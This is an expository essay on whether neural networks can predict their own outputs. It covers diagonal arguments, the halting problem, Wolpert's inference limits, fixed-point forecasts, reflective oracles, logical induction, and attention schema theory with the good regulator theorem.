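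## Can a network predict everything it will do?

A network that can simulate itself may still be unable to predict itself, because its output, unlike its weights, can change in response to the prediction. Some networks cannot correctly predict even one bit of their own behaviour, however large they are.

### A contrarian network

The small network from the first section had two inputs, a and b, and its output was 1 when exactly one of them was 1. We can add a layer that makes the network output the opposite of what it predicts. The old output, s, now serves as the prediction of the enlarged network's answer. The new layer has one neuron, h = max(0, s), and adds 1 − h to an unused coordinate of the stream, which holds the answer.

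With inputs (1, 0), s is 1 but the answer is 0, so the prediction is wrong. If an engineer changes the first layer so that s matches the network's original answers, the answers change too, because they depend on s.

| Inputs (a, b) | Announcement s | Answer | Repaired s | New answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

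All 16 possible rules for setting s from two yes-or-no inputs are wrong on all four combinations of those inputs. A correct announcement would have to satisfy s = 1 − s, and neither 0 nor 1 does. This equation doesn't depend on the network's width. Even if the layers that compute s were a million times wider than those of Llama 3.1 405B and held a full copy of the network's weights, s would still have to be either 0 or 1.

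The network's behaviour is deterministic, so anyone who knows the weights can fill in the table. Even the network can contain the right answer every time, if we add another coordinate, t, that holds 1 − s and that no later layer reads. The announcement s fails because the last layer reads it and outputs the opposite.

A language model can behave like this without special wiring. Suppose a user asks it to write down whether its next word will be "yes" or "no", and then to write the other one. If the model follows the instruction, its prediction will be wrong.

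### The path from forecast to output

The philosophers Rummens and Cuypers set out two separate conditions for the contradiction. The prediction must reach the system before it acts, and the system must then do the opposite of what was predicted. They reject the idea that the predictor fails because it is too slow or lacks information. Suppose it always announces 0 when it cannot find a consistent answer. Everyone, including the predictor, can then work out that the action will be 1. The predictor still cannot correctly announce 1, because that would make the action 0.

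*Constructive realization of self-referential prediction limits in quantum control* (Wani, Perales-Eceiza and colleagues, 2026) turns the same idea into a design for a laboratory experiment. A predictor receives a description of an experiment and must forecast, by a deadline, which bit the experiment will record. For any such predictor, the paper constructs an experiment whose controller runs the predictor on the experiment's own description and then makes the equipment record the opposite of the predicted bit. Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that the controller can have this description.

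In the simplest version, a single photon enters an interferometer, a device that splits light between two paths and recombines it. The controller selects one of two settings, and in the ideal case each setting sends the photon to a different detector. The forecast therefore fails because of the setting the controller selects, not because of quantum randomness.

Wani and colleagues call the route from the description, through the predictor, to the setting the "forbidden causal path". Blocking it within a run removes the contradiction, but the controller can then no longer adjust that run in response to an analysis of itself. The equipment may still log the description, audit it or use it to configure later runs. They find that current control hardware could support such a path but does not provide it by default.

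The contrarian network contradicts whatever it announces, on every input, whereas Wani and colleagues prove that for a given predictor there is an experiment it gets wrong. The same predictor may be right about many other experiments, and a different predictor may be right about this one.

### Popper and MacKay on predictions of oneself

Takács traces the argument to the philosopher Karl Popper, who in 1950 derived the impossibility of self-prediction from Kurt Gödel's work on what formal systems cannot prove. Popper also described a regress in which predicting oneself completely requires predicting oneself making that prediction, and so on without end (retold in Svozil, 2018, *Undecidability everywhere?*). He named the regress after Tristram Shandy, the narrator of Laurence Sterne's novel, who writes his life story more slowly than he lives it.

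Like Royce's, this regress arises only when the prediction must cover the computation used to make it, and a prediction of a single answer bit doesn't have to. The regress can arise even if the network doesn't output the opposite of what was predicted.

Popper also distinguished between whether an event is determined and whether someone can predict it. Rummens and Cuypers develop this by distinguishing an observer outside the universe from a predictor inside it. The outside observer can calculate both the forecast and the action that follows, but for the predictor inside, the forecast is one of the causes of what happens next.

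In a 1960 paper, *On the Logical Indeterminacy of a Free Choice*, the British brain scientist Donald MacKay imagined a scientist who could observe someone's brain completely and derive what they were about to choose. Onlookers would be right to believe the scientist. But if the person came to believe the prediction, that belief would change the brain state on which the prediction was based. MacKay concluded that the person would not be obliged to accept the prediction until they had made up their mind, even if they had no wish to defy it.

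A network faces a similar problem when it writes a forecast into its residual stream, because this changes the activations on which the forecast was based. The forecast may still be true, since the changed state may lead to the same output. MacKay's argument therefore shows that receiving a prediction can change the state it was based on, but not that the prediction must be false. The scientist could also look for a fixed point, a prediction that remains true after the person believes it.

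Nayakar and Srikanth (2012), in *Uncomputability and free will*, note that MacKay denied any connection between his argument and those of Gödel or Turing. They make the connection by constructing a program that falsifies predictions about itself. They also suggest that free choice involves something outside ordinary physics, but the construction gives little support for that, since the contrarian network needs only one extra neuron to falsify every announced prediction.

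### The halting problem

In the contrarian network, we chose the predictor and wired it in. Alan Turing's argument covers every possible predictor of a certain kind. It asks whether some program could determine, for any program and any input, whether that program will eventually stop. Svozil gives the proof in these steps:

1. Suppose a program PREDICT always answers this question correctly.
2. Build a program A that takes the text of any program B and asks PREDICT whether B stops when given its own text. If PREDICT answers that B stops, A runs forever. If PREDICT answers that B runs forever, A stops.
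3. Run A on its own text. If PREDICT answers that A stops, A runs forever, and if it answers that A runs forever, A stops.

PREDICT is wrong about A in both cases, so no such program exists. The question is undecidable, which means no single procedure answers every case correctly, although many individual cases are easy.

*Self-referential basis of undecidable dynamics* (Prokopenko, Harré and colleagues, 2017) lists three ingredients for this kind of undecidability. The system must be able to treat programs as data, access potentially unlimited space for computing, and perform negation. The contrarian network needs only the negation, because its wiring already makes s a forecast of its own answer.

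Undecidability requires unlimited space, which a single forward pass does not have. For a text of a given length, Llama 3.1 405B performs a fixed number of operations in its 126 layers and then stops. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run it to find its output, so the output is decidable. The contrarian network's output is decidable too, even though the network's own announcement is always wrong.

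Generating text takes a new forward pass for every token, so it is less obvious that the model will ever stop. Suppose it always picks the highest-scoring token and computes each new token from only the latest 128,000. There are about 2 to the power of 2.17 million texts of that length. After at most roughly that many tokens, the model must have either stopped or returned to an earlier text, in which case it will repeat itself forever. Running the model for long enough would therefore always show whether it stops, but this could take a number of steps with more than 650,000 digits.

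A suitable network with unlimited memory can run any program, as Musat's looped transformers do. The memory can be text that grows without limit and that the model can always read in full, or unlimited outside storage that the model can write to. No procedure can determine, for every such network and prompt, whether generation will stop. An observer also cannot calculate a maximum time to wait, because the longest time a program of n bits can run before stopping grows faster than any computable function of n, as Svozil explains.

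Even without a limit, a particular model may be easy to predict, for example if it always produces an end marker after ten tokens.

### Wolpert's theorem

Turing's proof concerns programs that can run for unlimited time. In *On the Computational Capabilities of Physical Systems Part II*, Wolpert proved that "no physical computer is predictable to itself", however fast or powerful it is. His definition of a computer covers almost any device that takes inputs and answers questions about the world. Such a computer is predictable to itself if, for every yes-or-no question about its own answer, some input leads it to respond correctly.

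One of these questions is whether the computer will answer "no" to that same question. If it answers "yes", it is wrong because it didn't answer "no". If it answers "no", it is wrong because the correct answer was "yes".

If 1 means yes and 0 means no, even the original small network, without contrary wiring, cannot use its output bit to answer correctly whether that bit will be 0. A second output could answer correctly, but someone could then ask the same question about the second output.

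Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, reduces the idea to two functions on the set of possible histories of the universe. For each history u, X(u) is how someone sets up the device, including the question it is to answer, and Y(u) is its answer, either 1 for yes or −1 for no. The device infers a quantity Γ if, for every possible value γ, there is a setup x such that

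whenever X(u) = x, Y(u) = 1 exactly when Γ(u) = γ.

Let Γ be the device's own answer, Y, and let γ be −1. The condition then requires Y(u) to be 1 exactly when it is −1, which is impossible. So every device has at least one quantity it cannot infer, though a second device may be able to.

The proof holds in a finite universe without chaos or quantum effects, and the device need not be capable of self-reference. The proof doesn't depend on the order of events either, so it applies to observation and memory as well as prediction. In *Physical limits of inference*, Wolpert (2007) compares such limits to the halting theorem and concludes that, in a limited sense, Laplace was wrong to think that enough knowledge of the present would make the future perfectly predictable.

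The theorem is general, but the one question it guarantees a device will get wrong may be of no interest. It does not imply that a network must be wrong about whether it can translate French or how it will answer a geography question.

Wolpert also proved, in *On the Computational Capabilities of Physical Systems Part I*, that two computers cannot each predict the other if their inputs can be set independently. If the first has to match the second's answer bit and the second has to give the opposite of the first's, they cannot both be right. The second paper extends this to longer loops, where each computer predicts the next and the last predicts the first. The theorem therefore rules out two networks that can each predict everything about the other's answers, but it does not rule out one network predicting another that cannot predict it in return.

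### How long self-prediction takes

The arguments so far would apply even to a predictor with unlimited computing power. A separate argument is that forecasting an output may take a network as much computation as producing it, even if the forecast does not affect the output.

Lloyd (2012), in *A Turing Test for Free Will*, argues that this explains why people feel free. He treats anyone or anything that makes yes-or-no decisions as a program, called a decider. To ensure that every decision takes finite time, he counts a decider as answering "no" if it has not answered within T steps, where T depends on the length of the program and its input.

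We can picture all the decisions as a table with a row for each decider d and a column for each problem k. Deciders and problems both have numbers, so the table has a diagonal, on which each decider faces the problem with its own number. Let f(d, k) be the entry for decider d and problem k, and suppose that a general method could compute any entry within T steps. Define a new decider by

g(k) = NOT f(k, k).

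Suppose a table lists what every decider that runs within T steps outputs on each decider's number, and suppose f(i, j) computes decider i's output on number j. Define g(n) = NOT f(n, n), which flips the entries on the diagonal. If f takes at most T steps, then so does g, ignoring the small extra time for the flip, so g is one of the deciders in the table. But at g's own number, the table gives g(g) = f(g, g), while the definition gives g(g) = NOT f(g, g). This contradiction shows that no general method can compute every entry within T steps, so a method that computes them all must sometimes take longer than the decider it predicts.

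Lloyd extends the result to deciders that can simulate any decider, including themselves, and concludes that simulating themselves is less efficient than simply making the decision.

The proof does not show this for every decider, because it concerns a method that has to work for all of them. A decider that always answers "yes" can predict itself with almost no computation. Lloyd points out that only some decisions must be unpredictable.

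His proof adapts a 1965 proof by Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns, the origin of the time-hierarchy theorems. According to these theorems, programs given sufficiently more time can solve some problems that no program can solve within a smaller limit, so some computations have no large shortcut. But the theorems do not identify which networks lack such a shortcut, and they concern problems whose inputs can be arbitrarily long. For a transformer with a maximum text length, a large enough lookup table could in principle replace the computation.

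Many real systems can be predicted without simulating every detail. For example, astronomers can calculate the orbits of gas planets from Kepler's laws without following every gas molecule (Krumm and Müller, *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism*, 2021). Stephen Wolfram proposed that other systems are computationally irreducible, meaning that nobody can find out what they will do without simulating them in nearly full detail. Hervé Zwirn and Jean-Paul Delahaye later gave a formal definition, roughly that any efficient program for the nth step must also compute the steps before it. Krumm and Müller note that it is unclear how many functions meet this definition.

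They make the stronger conjecture that a universal computer reproducing another program's output will typically have to represent that program's computation step by step, however much time it has. They could not settle the conjecture, and it allows exceptions even if it is true.

Whether a network can predict its output with less computation than it takes to produce it therefore depends on the network and the input. Suppose that on some prompt, the last 60 layers of Llama 3.1 405B leave the highest-scoring token unchanged. A readout after layer 66 could then predict the output with almost half of the layers still to run. On another prompt, the last few layers might change the result in a way that no simpler computation can predict. A model asked for the last word of an essay it hasn't written can always write the essay first, but that takes as long as doing the task. Only experiments can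 show how often language models can predict their outputs faster than that.

### Predictions the network never reads

None of these results prevents another system from predicting the network. Aaronson (2013) makes this objection to arguments based on self-reference or on the computation required, since a second agent needs only slightly more computing power than the one it predicts. The time-hierarchy theorem is close to tight, so it allows a simulator only a little slower than the programs it simulates. Lloyd gives an everyday example. For years he studied the menu of the same restaurant in Santa Fe and felt free to order anything, but he always chose the half plate of chile rellenos, and his wife knew in advance that he would.

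Aaronson points out that the predictor can also avoid provoking a reaction by sealing its forecast in an envelope. A cryptographic commitment does the same job. The predictor publishes a scrambled version of the forecast that others cannot read and that it cannot change later. Krumm and Müller imagine a computer in a locked safe that simulates a cook to find out what he will make for breakfast. The cook does not see the result before he decides, so he cannot deliberately make something else.

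Keeping the forecast secret is not enough if the network can work it out alone. Rummens and Cuypers discuss an older version of the paradox in which the predicted system has the same information and abilities as the predictor, so it can make the same prediction and do the opposite without being told anything. A network could do this by running the predictor as a subroutine, as the controller does in the experiment by Wani and colleagues. To be right about such a network, a predictor must therefore use more computation than the network can give the subroutine, or use a method or information that the network lacks. Slightly more computation can be enough, because a network that runs out of time has to give some default answer, which the predictor can go on to calculate.

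The coordinate t in the contrarian network is a sealed forecast stored inside the network it describes. Other parts of the network could use t, for instance to warn a user that the announcement is unreliable, as long as those parts do not affect the answer. A self-model can therefore include a correct forecast, although the network cannot use it for every purpose.

### How much does the argument exclude?

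Most networks have no layer that contradicts their own forecasts. For a given input, an answer bit can be 0 whatever the forecast, 1 whatever the forecast, the same as the forecast, or the opposite of it. Only the last case makes every forecast wrong. A network whose answer doesn't depend on its forecast can predict itself correctly if it has enough computing power or a shortcut, and the diagonal argument doesn't rule this out.

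A network that is contrarian in one situation may be predictable in all the others. If it contradicts its announcement on one of 1,000 questions, the announcement can still be right about the other 999. Lloyd makes a similar point about the halting problem. Any method of predicting decisions must fail some of the time, but better methods can fail less and less often. A predictor that may answer "I don't know" can also avoid being wrong in cases it cannot settle.

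The argument from size shows that a single stream vector can hold only a small fraction of the detail in the weights, but it does little to rule out a one-bit forecast, which fits in any stream. The argument from self-reference applies at every width, but it may rule out only a one-bit forecast in one situation, and an engineer can remove the obstacle by cutting the connection from forecast to output. Even the contrarian network could correctly represent that its announcements are always wrong.

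## Which forms of self-prediction escape the diagonal argument?

The contrarian network cannot give a correct prediction of its own answer because its last layer swaps 0 and 1, which leaves neither value unchanged. Many other reactions to a prediction do leave some value unchanged, and a network that reacts in one of those ways can give that value as its prediction and be right. A theorem William Lawvere proved in 1969 covers both cases.

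### Lawvere's theorem

Yanofsky, in *A Universal Approach to Self-Referential Paradoxes, Incompleteness and Fixed Points*, restates the theorem in terms of ordinary sets and functions. Imagine a table with a row and a column for every member of some collection, such as all programs. The entry f(t, u) is the value that u assigns to t. Let α be a rule that turns each value into a value, which we can think of as a reaction. Applying α to the diagonal, where each member assigns a value to itself, gives a new function:

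g(t) = α(f(t, t))

Suppose g is already in the table as the column of some member u. At t = u, the column contains f(u, u) and g gives α(f(u, u)). These must be equal, so f(u, u) is a fixed point of α.

If α has no fixed point, g cannot be in the table, so the table is incomplete. Yanofsky derives Turing's halting theorem this way, and Lloyd's argument about deciders has the same form. But if the table does contain g for every allowed reaction, each of those reactions must have a fixed point. Kleene's recursion theorem is an example in which the reactions are edits to programs.

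Any set with two or more values has some reaction without a fixed point, so adding values doesn't avoid the problem unless we also restrict which reactions are allowed. The reaction 9 − i changes every digit from 0 to 9, because 4.5 is not a digit. A third truth value, "meaningless", doesn't help with a sentence that calls itself false or meaningless, because if the sentence is meaningless, it is true. But if we allow every number from 0 to 9 and only continuous reactions, meaning those without jumps, then every reaction has a fixed point, which for 9 − i is 4.5.

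### Predicting a probability

Suppose someone tells a network that it will answer "yes" with probability p, and the network then answers "yes" with probability f(p). The prediction is correct if f(p) = p. If f is continuous, at least one correct prediction exists, because f(p) − p is at least 0 at p = 0 and at most 0 at p = 1, so it must equal 0 somewhere.

| Reaction to the prediction | Probability of "yes", f(p) | Correct predictions |
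|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Leans against it | 1 − p | 0.5 |
| Contradicts it sharply | 1 if p < 0.5, otherwise 0 | None |
| Contradicts it, but tosses a coin at 0.5 | 1 below 0.5, 0.5 at 0.5, 0 above | 0.5 |
| Exaggerates it | 3p² − 2p³ | 0, 0.5 and 1 |
| Follows it | p | Every p |

The sharp contrarian has no correct prediction because its probability jumps from 1 to 0 without taking any value in between. If it instead tosses a coin at the threshold, its probability there takes the missing value, and a correct prediction exists.

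A language model already has intermediate values because it computes a probability for every token before a sampling procedure picks one. It could therefore predict the probability of "yes" correctly even if it could not predict which token the procedure will pick. If the procedure always picks the highest-scoring token, the answer can again jump between "yes" and "no", and there may be no correct prediction.

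Economists faced the same problem with public forecasts. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) traces it to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because publishing a forecast can make it false. In 1954, Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, used fixed-point theorems to prove that a forecast can influence the outcome and still match it on average, but they did not show how to find such a forecast efficiently.

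Perdomo's method works even when the reaction has jumps, because the forecaster can randomise. Against the sharp contrarian, for example, a forecaster could announce 0.49 half the time and 0.51 the other half. The answer is "yes" after every 0.49 and "no" after every 0.51, so "yes" comes up half the time, which matches the average forecast even though each individual forecast is badly wrong.

Perdomo's definition of a valid forecast therefore specifies which tests the forecast must pass. If p is the forecast and y is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", the average of c(p)·(y − p) must be close to zero for every test c in a chosen collection. In this example, the average is 0 for the constant test c = 1 but 0.255 for a test that picks out forecasts below 0.5. The method does not require the reaction to be known in advance. It learns from n observed outcomes, and for many collections of tests its error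 shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

### A language that describes its own probabilities

Alfred Tarski proved in the 1930s that no sufficiently expressive language can define which of its own sentences are true. If it could, it would contain a sentence that calls itself untrue, and neither truth value would fit. At a workshop of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász found what MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) calls a "loophole" in this theorem. A language cannot contain its own truth predicate, but it can contain a symbol P for the probabilities assigned to its own sentences. These probabilities obey the following rule for every sentence φ and all rational numbers a and b:

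if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1

In *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, Yudkowsky applies this rule to the sentence "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%." If the sentence's probability were below 0.3, the rule would make the system certain of that fact, and therefore certain of the sentence, so its probability would be 1. If its probability were above 0.3, the system would be certain that the sentence was false, so its probability would be 0. The only consistent value is 0.3. The system is then certain that the probability is between 0.2999 and 0.3001, but it assigns only a 30% chance to the probability being below 0.3.

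Under this rule, the system cannot be certain of the exact value of every probability it assigns. If the rule used ≤ instead of <, the contradiction would return. The system also cannot be certain of the rule as a general statement about itself. The loss of exactness is minor in practice because, as a commenter on Yudkowsky's post pointed out, programmers already avoid relying on exact comparisons of rounded numbers. A more serious limitation is that the proof shows suitable probabilities exist but gives no way to compute them.

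### Oracles that answer borderline questions at random

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) applies a similar idea to programs. An oracle is an imaginary device that a program can consult for answers it may be unable to compute. The paper's oracle takes a program M and a number p. It answers 1 if M outputs 1 with probability greater than p and 0 if that probability is less than p, but it may answer at random if the two are equal. M can consult the same oracle, including about itself.

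They test this on a program that queries the oracle about whether its own chance of outputting 1 is above one half, then outputs the opposite of the answer. If the oracle answers 1 with probability q, the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − q. If 1 − q were above one half, the oracle would always answer 1, making 1 − q equal to 0. If 1 − q were below one half, the oracle would always answer 0, making 1 − q equal to 1. Only q = ½ is consistent, as with the contrarian that tosses a coin at the threshold.

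A program can therefore learn the probabilities of its own outputs, but it doesn't get definite answers to borderline questions. The general existence proof doesn't provide an algorithm. Fallenstein and colleagues give a construction for a finite list of questions, provided the programs ask only those questions and make a limited number of calls to the oracle. They convert the list into a game whose Nash equilibria provide the oracle's answers. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which no player gains by changing strategy alone. A list of n questions with at most B calls per program needs n(2B + 1) players, so the contrarian program needs three. Any method for finding Nash equilibria can then compute these answers, but no known method is fast for all large games.

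A game can have several equilibria, and each one corresponds to a different reflective oracle. Suppose two programs each choose left or right and get a reward only if they choose the same side. They could both choose left, both choose right or both toss a coin. Each of these outcomes has its own oracle, which would be right about the behaviour it helps to produce. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) notes that it is hard to justify assuming that all the players use the same oracle. It also reports that some reflective oracles are limit-computable, meaning that a program can keep revising its answers until each one settles, though it may never be able to tell when that has happened. Other reflective oracles are not limit-computable.

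### A market in statements about itself

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) provides an algorithm that can, in principle, be run. It assigns probabilities to mathematical statements, including statements about its own probabilities, and revises them at each time step. Each probability is treated as the price of a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise. The prices must prevent any trader who computes trades efficiently and risks only a limited amount from making unlimited profits.

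For each day n, consider the statement "this statement's price on day n is below 80 cents", where the price is for a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. If the price were clearly below 80 cents, the share would be worth $1 and traders would buy it. If the price were clearly above, the share would be worthless and they would sell. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the prices of such statements approach 80 cents as n grows. Eventually the price is so close to 80 cents that no efficient trader can predict which side it will fall on.

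As in the probability example, this result depends on continuity, so each trader's purchases must change gradually with the price. Each day, the algorithm looks for prices that stay the same when the traders' net purchases are added to them and the results are kept between 0 and 1. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which extends the argument about f(p) − p to many dimensions, guarantees that such prices exist. At those prices, the traders as a group buy only at $1 and sell only at $0, so they cannot profit. The algorithm finds a close approximation to these prices by brute-force search.

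A second theorem covers any sequence of ordinary statements that a program can list efficiently. Each day, the algorithm judges whether its price for that day's statement lies in a given interval. If the price is more than some margin from both ends of the interval, the algorithm becomes almost certain of the correct answer. Both the margin and the remaining doubt shrink to zero over time.

The algorithm's beliefs about itself become accurate only in the limit, so they aren't guaranteed to be accurate on any particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds on the speed of convergence are poor and call the algorithm theoretically interesting but impractical.

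*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter version of the work, explains that the algorithm's access to its future beliefs also has limited precision. Suppose a statement is true only if the probability the algorithm later assigns to it is below 0.5. The algorithm now gives the statement a probability close to zero on the condition that this later probability will be exactly 0.5, but about 0.5 on the condition that it will be extremely close to 0.5.

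### Correct but uninformative predictions

A correct prediction can provide little information. For the network that answers "yes" less often when it predicts a higher probability of "yes", 0.5 is correct, but anyone who knows this can guess the answer no better than by tossing a coin. The correct prediction is much more useful for the network that answers "yes" 90% of the time whatever it predicts.

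The network that exaggerates has three correct predictions: 0, 0.5 and 1. If the prediction is 1, the network always answers "yes" and the squared error is zero. If it is 0.5, the average squared error is 0.25, which is higher than for any other prediction, including the incorrect ones. Perdomo proves that forecasts about many different cases can likewise pass every test in a very broad collection while explaining none of the variation in outcomes and having the largest error of all the alternatives.

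A prediction can also cause the behaviour that makes it correct. *Performative Prediction* (2020) gives the example of a bank that expects a borrower to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. In the extreme case where f(p) = p for all p, every prediction is correct, including one chosen at random. A language model that writes "I will refuse this request" and then refuses in order to stay consistent has predicted itself accurately, but this is weak evidence that it had a model of its own behaviour when it wrote the sentence.

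### Can a trained network find a fixed point?

If an engineer reserves one coordinate of a standard transformer's residual stream for a forecast of the probability that the next token is "yes", at least one forecast is correct. This is because, with the weights and text fixed and ignoring rounding, the actual probability varies continuously with that coordinate. In a mixture of experts, the guarantee can fail because a small change in the coordinate may send the token to different experts and make the probability jump. The guarantee also fails if the model writes its forecast as text. If the model then outputs "yes" exactly when the number it wrote is below 50%, any number it writes will be wrong.

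Even when a correct forecast exists, the network has to find it. One method is to try a forecast, see what probability results and use that as the next forecast. With f(p) = 1 − p and a first forecast of 0.3, the forecasts alternate between 0.3 and 0.7 and never reach the correct value, 0.5. With the exaggerating reaction, a first forecast of 0.6 leads to 0.65, then 0.72, and on towards 1, so the method approaches one correct forecast but moves away from another.

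Repeatedly halving the interval that contains the fixed point is more reliable, and ten steps narrow it to about 0.001. But every step requires running the part of the network between the forecast and the output. If Llama 3.1 405B produced its forecast after layer 66, ten steps would mean running the remaining 60 layers ten times, as much computation as 600 layers. Halving also doesn't extend easily to several forecasts that affect one another. Trying ten values for each of 20 such forecasts would mean checking 10²⁰ combinations.

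Training could in principle do the search in advance. *Performative Prediction* studies models retrained on data that their earlier predictions influenced, and examines when a stable model exists, meaning one that retraining leaves unchanged. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the definition of stability to random mixtures of models. But a stable model can be a poor one. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a case in which methods for finding stable models converge to the model with the highest error on the data it produces.

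Ordinary training on existing text doesn't create this kind of feedback, because the text doesn't change with the model's predictions. It therefore doesn't directly reward the model for finding a consistent forecast of its own output. Training that does reward self-prediction could also change the reaction f, as in networks that become easier to predict through training. If a change in the forecast moves the actual probability by at most a tenth as much, each round of trying and correcting a forecast reduces the error at least tenfold.

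## Why would a system keep a simplified model of its own attention?

A network that can't hold a complete model of itself can still hold many incomplete ones, though most would be useless to it. A simplified model of its own attention might be useful. The Princeton neuroscientist Michael Graziano and his colleagues developed attention schema theory to explain awareness in people. According to the theory, the brain keeps a rough description of its own attention because this helps it control that attention, and people's belief that they have subjective experience comes from the same description.

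### Attention and the attention schema

*The attention schema theory* (Graziano and Webb, 2015) uses "attention" to mean a competition between signals in the brain. When someone attends to an apple, the signals that represent it grow stronger and suppress competing signals, so the apple has more influence on memory, decisions and movement. A bright flash can win the competition because it is intense, and the brain can also favour signals that suit the current task.

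The attention schema is a brain's information about its own attention, such as where that attention is directed and what it is likely to do next. Without the schema, a brain could still attend to an apple and process its colour and shape accurately, but it would have no basis for reporting that it was aware of the apple. Graziano and Webb argue that such a report requires representations of the apple, the self, and the attention that links the two.

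In attention schema theory, the idea of a simplified model of attention is based on the body schema, the brain's running estimate of posture and limb position. If someone's hand is nearer to a cup than their body schema indicates, they reach too far and may knock the cup over. The body schema leaves out muscle attachments and the chemistry of contraction because planning a reach doesn't require them. For the same reason, according to the theory, the attention schema should leave out neurons, synapses and the competition between signals.

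In *A conceptual framework for consciousness*, Graziano (2022) expects the schema to describe the current state of attention and to predict how it will change and how it will affect decisions, emotion and memory. He thinks even the description of the current state would be extremely complex, since people can attend in varying degrees to many sights, sounds and thoughts. Llama 3.1 405B would have a similar problem, since a schema in its residual stream would have to summarise the millions of attention strengths the model computes for each token of a long text.

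A model can be useful even when it depicts something that doesn't exist. Graziano describes experiments in which people saw a face staring at an object, and their visual systems produced a faint motion signal running from the face to the object. They were also more likely to think the object would tip over. No beam actually leaves the eye. But when researchers added a similar hidden motion signal to pictures, it changed which face people judged more attentive. The false signal may therefore help people keep track of who is attending to what.

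### Steering a noisy spotlight

Suppose a system has to keep a spotlight on a target along a wall. At each step it moves the spotlight by a distance it chooses, and a random jolt with variance 1 pushes the spotlight off course. The system also receives a reading of the spotlight's position, with a random error of variance 6.

If the system ignores the readings, the jolts add up to a typical error of 10 units after 100 steps. If it moves the full distance from the reading to the target, the next error combines the error in the reading with a new jolt and has a variance of 7. Moving only a third of that distance averages out much of the noise and lowers the variance to 3, but it makes the spotlight slower to follow a moving target.

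The system can avoid this trade-off by keeping an estimate of where the spotlight points. After each move, it adds the move to its old estimate and shifts the result a third of the way towards the new reading. It then moves the spotlight by the full distance between the estimate and the target. Combining a prediction of variance 3 with a reading of variance 6 gives an estimate of variance 1/(1/3 + 1/6) = 2, and the next jolt raises the variance back to 3.

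| Rule for each move | Typical error with a fixed target | One step after the target jumps 30 units |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the readings | 10 after 100 steps and growing | No extra error from the jump |
| Full distance from reading to target | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| A third of that distance | 1.7 | 20 |
| Full distance from estimate to target | 1.7 | 1.7 |

The estimate is a single number and includes nothing about the lamp or the motor that turns it. It works because the system can respond fully to a change in the target but only weakly to a noisy reading.

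Now suppose that a distracting object pulls the spotlight 2 units to the left at every step. If the system's estimate ignores the pull, the spotlight settles 6 units to the left of the target, where correcting a third of the error cancels the pull. A system that also predicts the pull can move the spotlight an extra 2 units to the right at each step and keep it on target. This is why Graziano's schema includes predictions as well as a description of the present state.

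### What the good regulator theorem proves

Graziano argues that people control their attention well, that good control requires a model, and that the brain must therefore have an attention schema. The second step resembles the slogan that every good regulator must be a model of what it regulates, which comes from the title of a paper by two cyberneticians. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, consider a system whose state S varies with fixed probabilities and a regulator that responds with an action R. Together, S and R determine an outcome Z. They call a regulator optimal if it makes H(Z), the average uncertainty about the outcome, as small as possible. They prove that the simplest optimal regulator follows a fixed rule h that gives one action for each state:

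R = h(S)

For the proof, suppose that in some state an optimal regulator sometimes takes an action leading to outcome z₁ and sometimes one leading to z₂. Shifting probability from the less likely outcome to the more likely one would lower H(Z), so the regulator wasn't optimal. All the actions it uses in a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome. It can drop all but one of them without changing any outcome, which leaves a rule of the form h.

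Suppose the jolts to the spotlight are −1, 0 or 1, and the regulator sees each jolt before correcting it. The error is Z = S + R, where S is the jolt and R is the correction. The rule R = −S always gives an error of 0, so it is optimal, and its "model" of the jolts consists only of a minus sign. The rule R = 5 − S always leaves the spotlight 5 units from the target, but it is also optimal by this definition because H(Z) measures only how much the outcome varies.

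The theorem is therefore much weaker than its slogan. Conant and Ashby acknowledge that a regulator can be optimal without being a model, though they call such regulators unnecessarily complex. Wentworth objects in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) that a regulator that merely copied the system's state to its output would count as a model. The proof also assumes that the regulator has perfect information about that state. It does not show that the regulator contains an internal estimate like the spotlight system's.

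Wentworth gives conditions under which a regulator does need a model of the system it regulates. Suppose it receives some data, can keep only a summary, and finds out later which of many tasks it has to perform. Suppose also that any difference in what the data imply about the system matters for at least one task. If the regulator must act optimally and store as little as possible, its summary must be equivalent to the probabilities of the system's possible states, given the data. In the spotlight example, a system that learns the target in advance can store just the next move, but if it learns the target only after the reading is gone, it has to store an estimate of the position. A brain that must redirect its attention for tasks it can't foresee is closer to the second case.

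Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, proved a version that covers every good regulator, using a looser notion of a model. They call an agent a good regulator if there is some set of acceptable joint states that the agent and its environment never leave once inside. An observer can then treat each state of the agent as a belief that the environment is in one of the states paired with that agent state in the set. These beliefs change consistently as the agent acts and senses. Even a doorstop meets the definition, with one state and one belief that never changes. The theorem guarantees that an observer can interpret the agent as having a model, which may be trivial, but it doesn't guarantee a self-model that the agent's other parts can use.

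### Can a system control its attention without a model?

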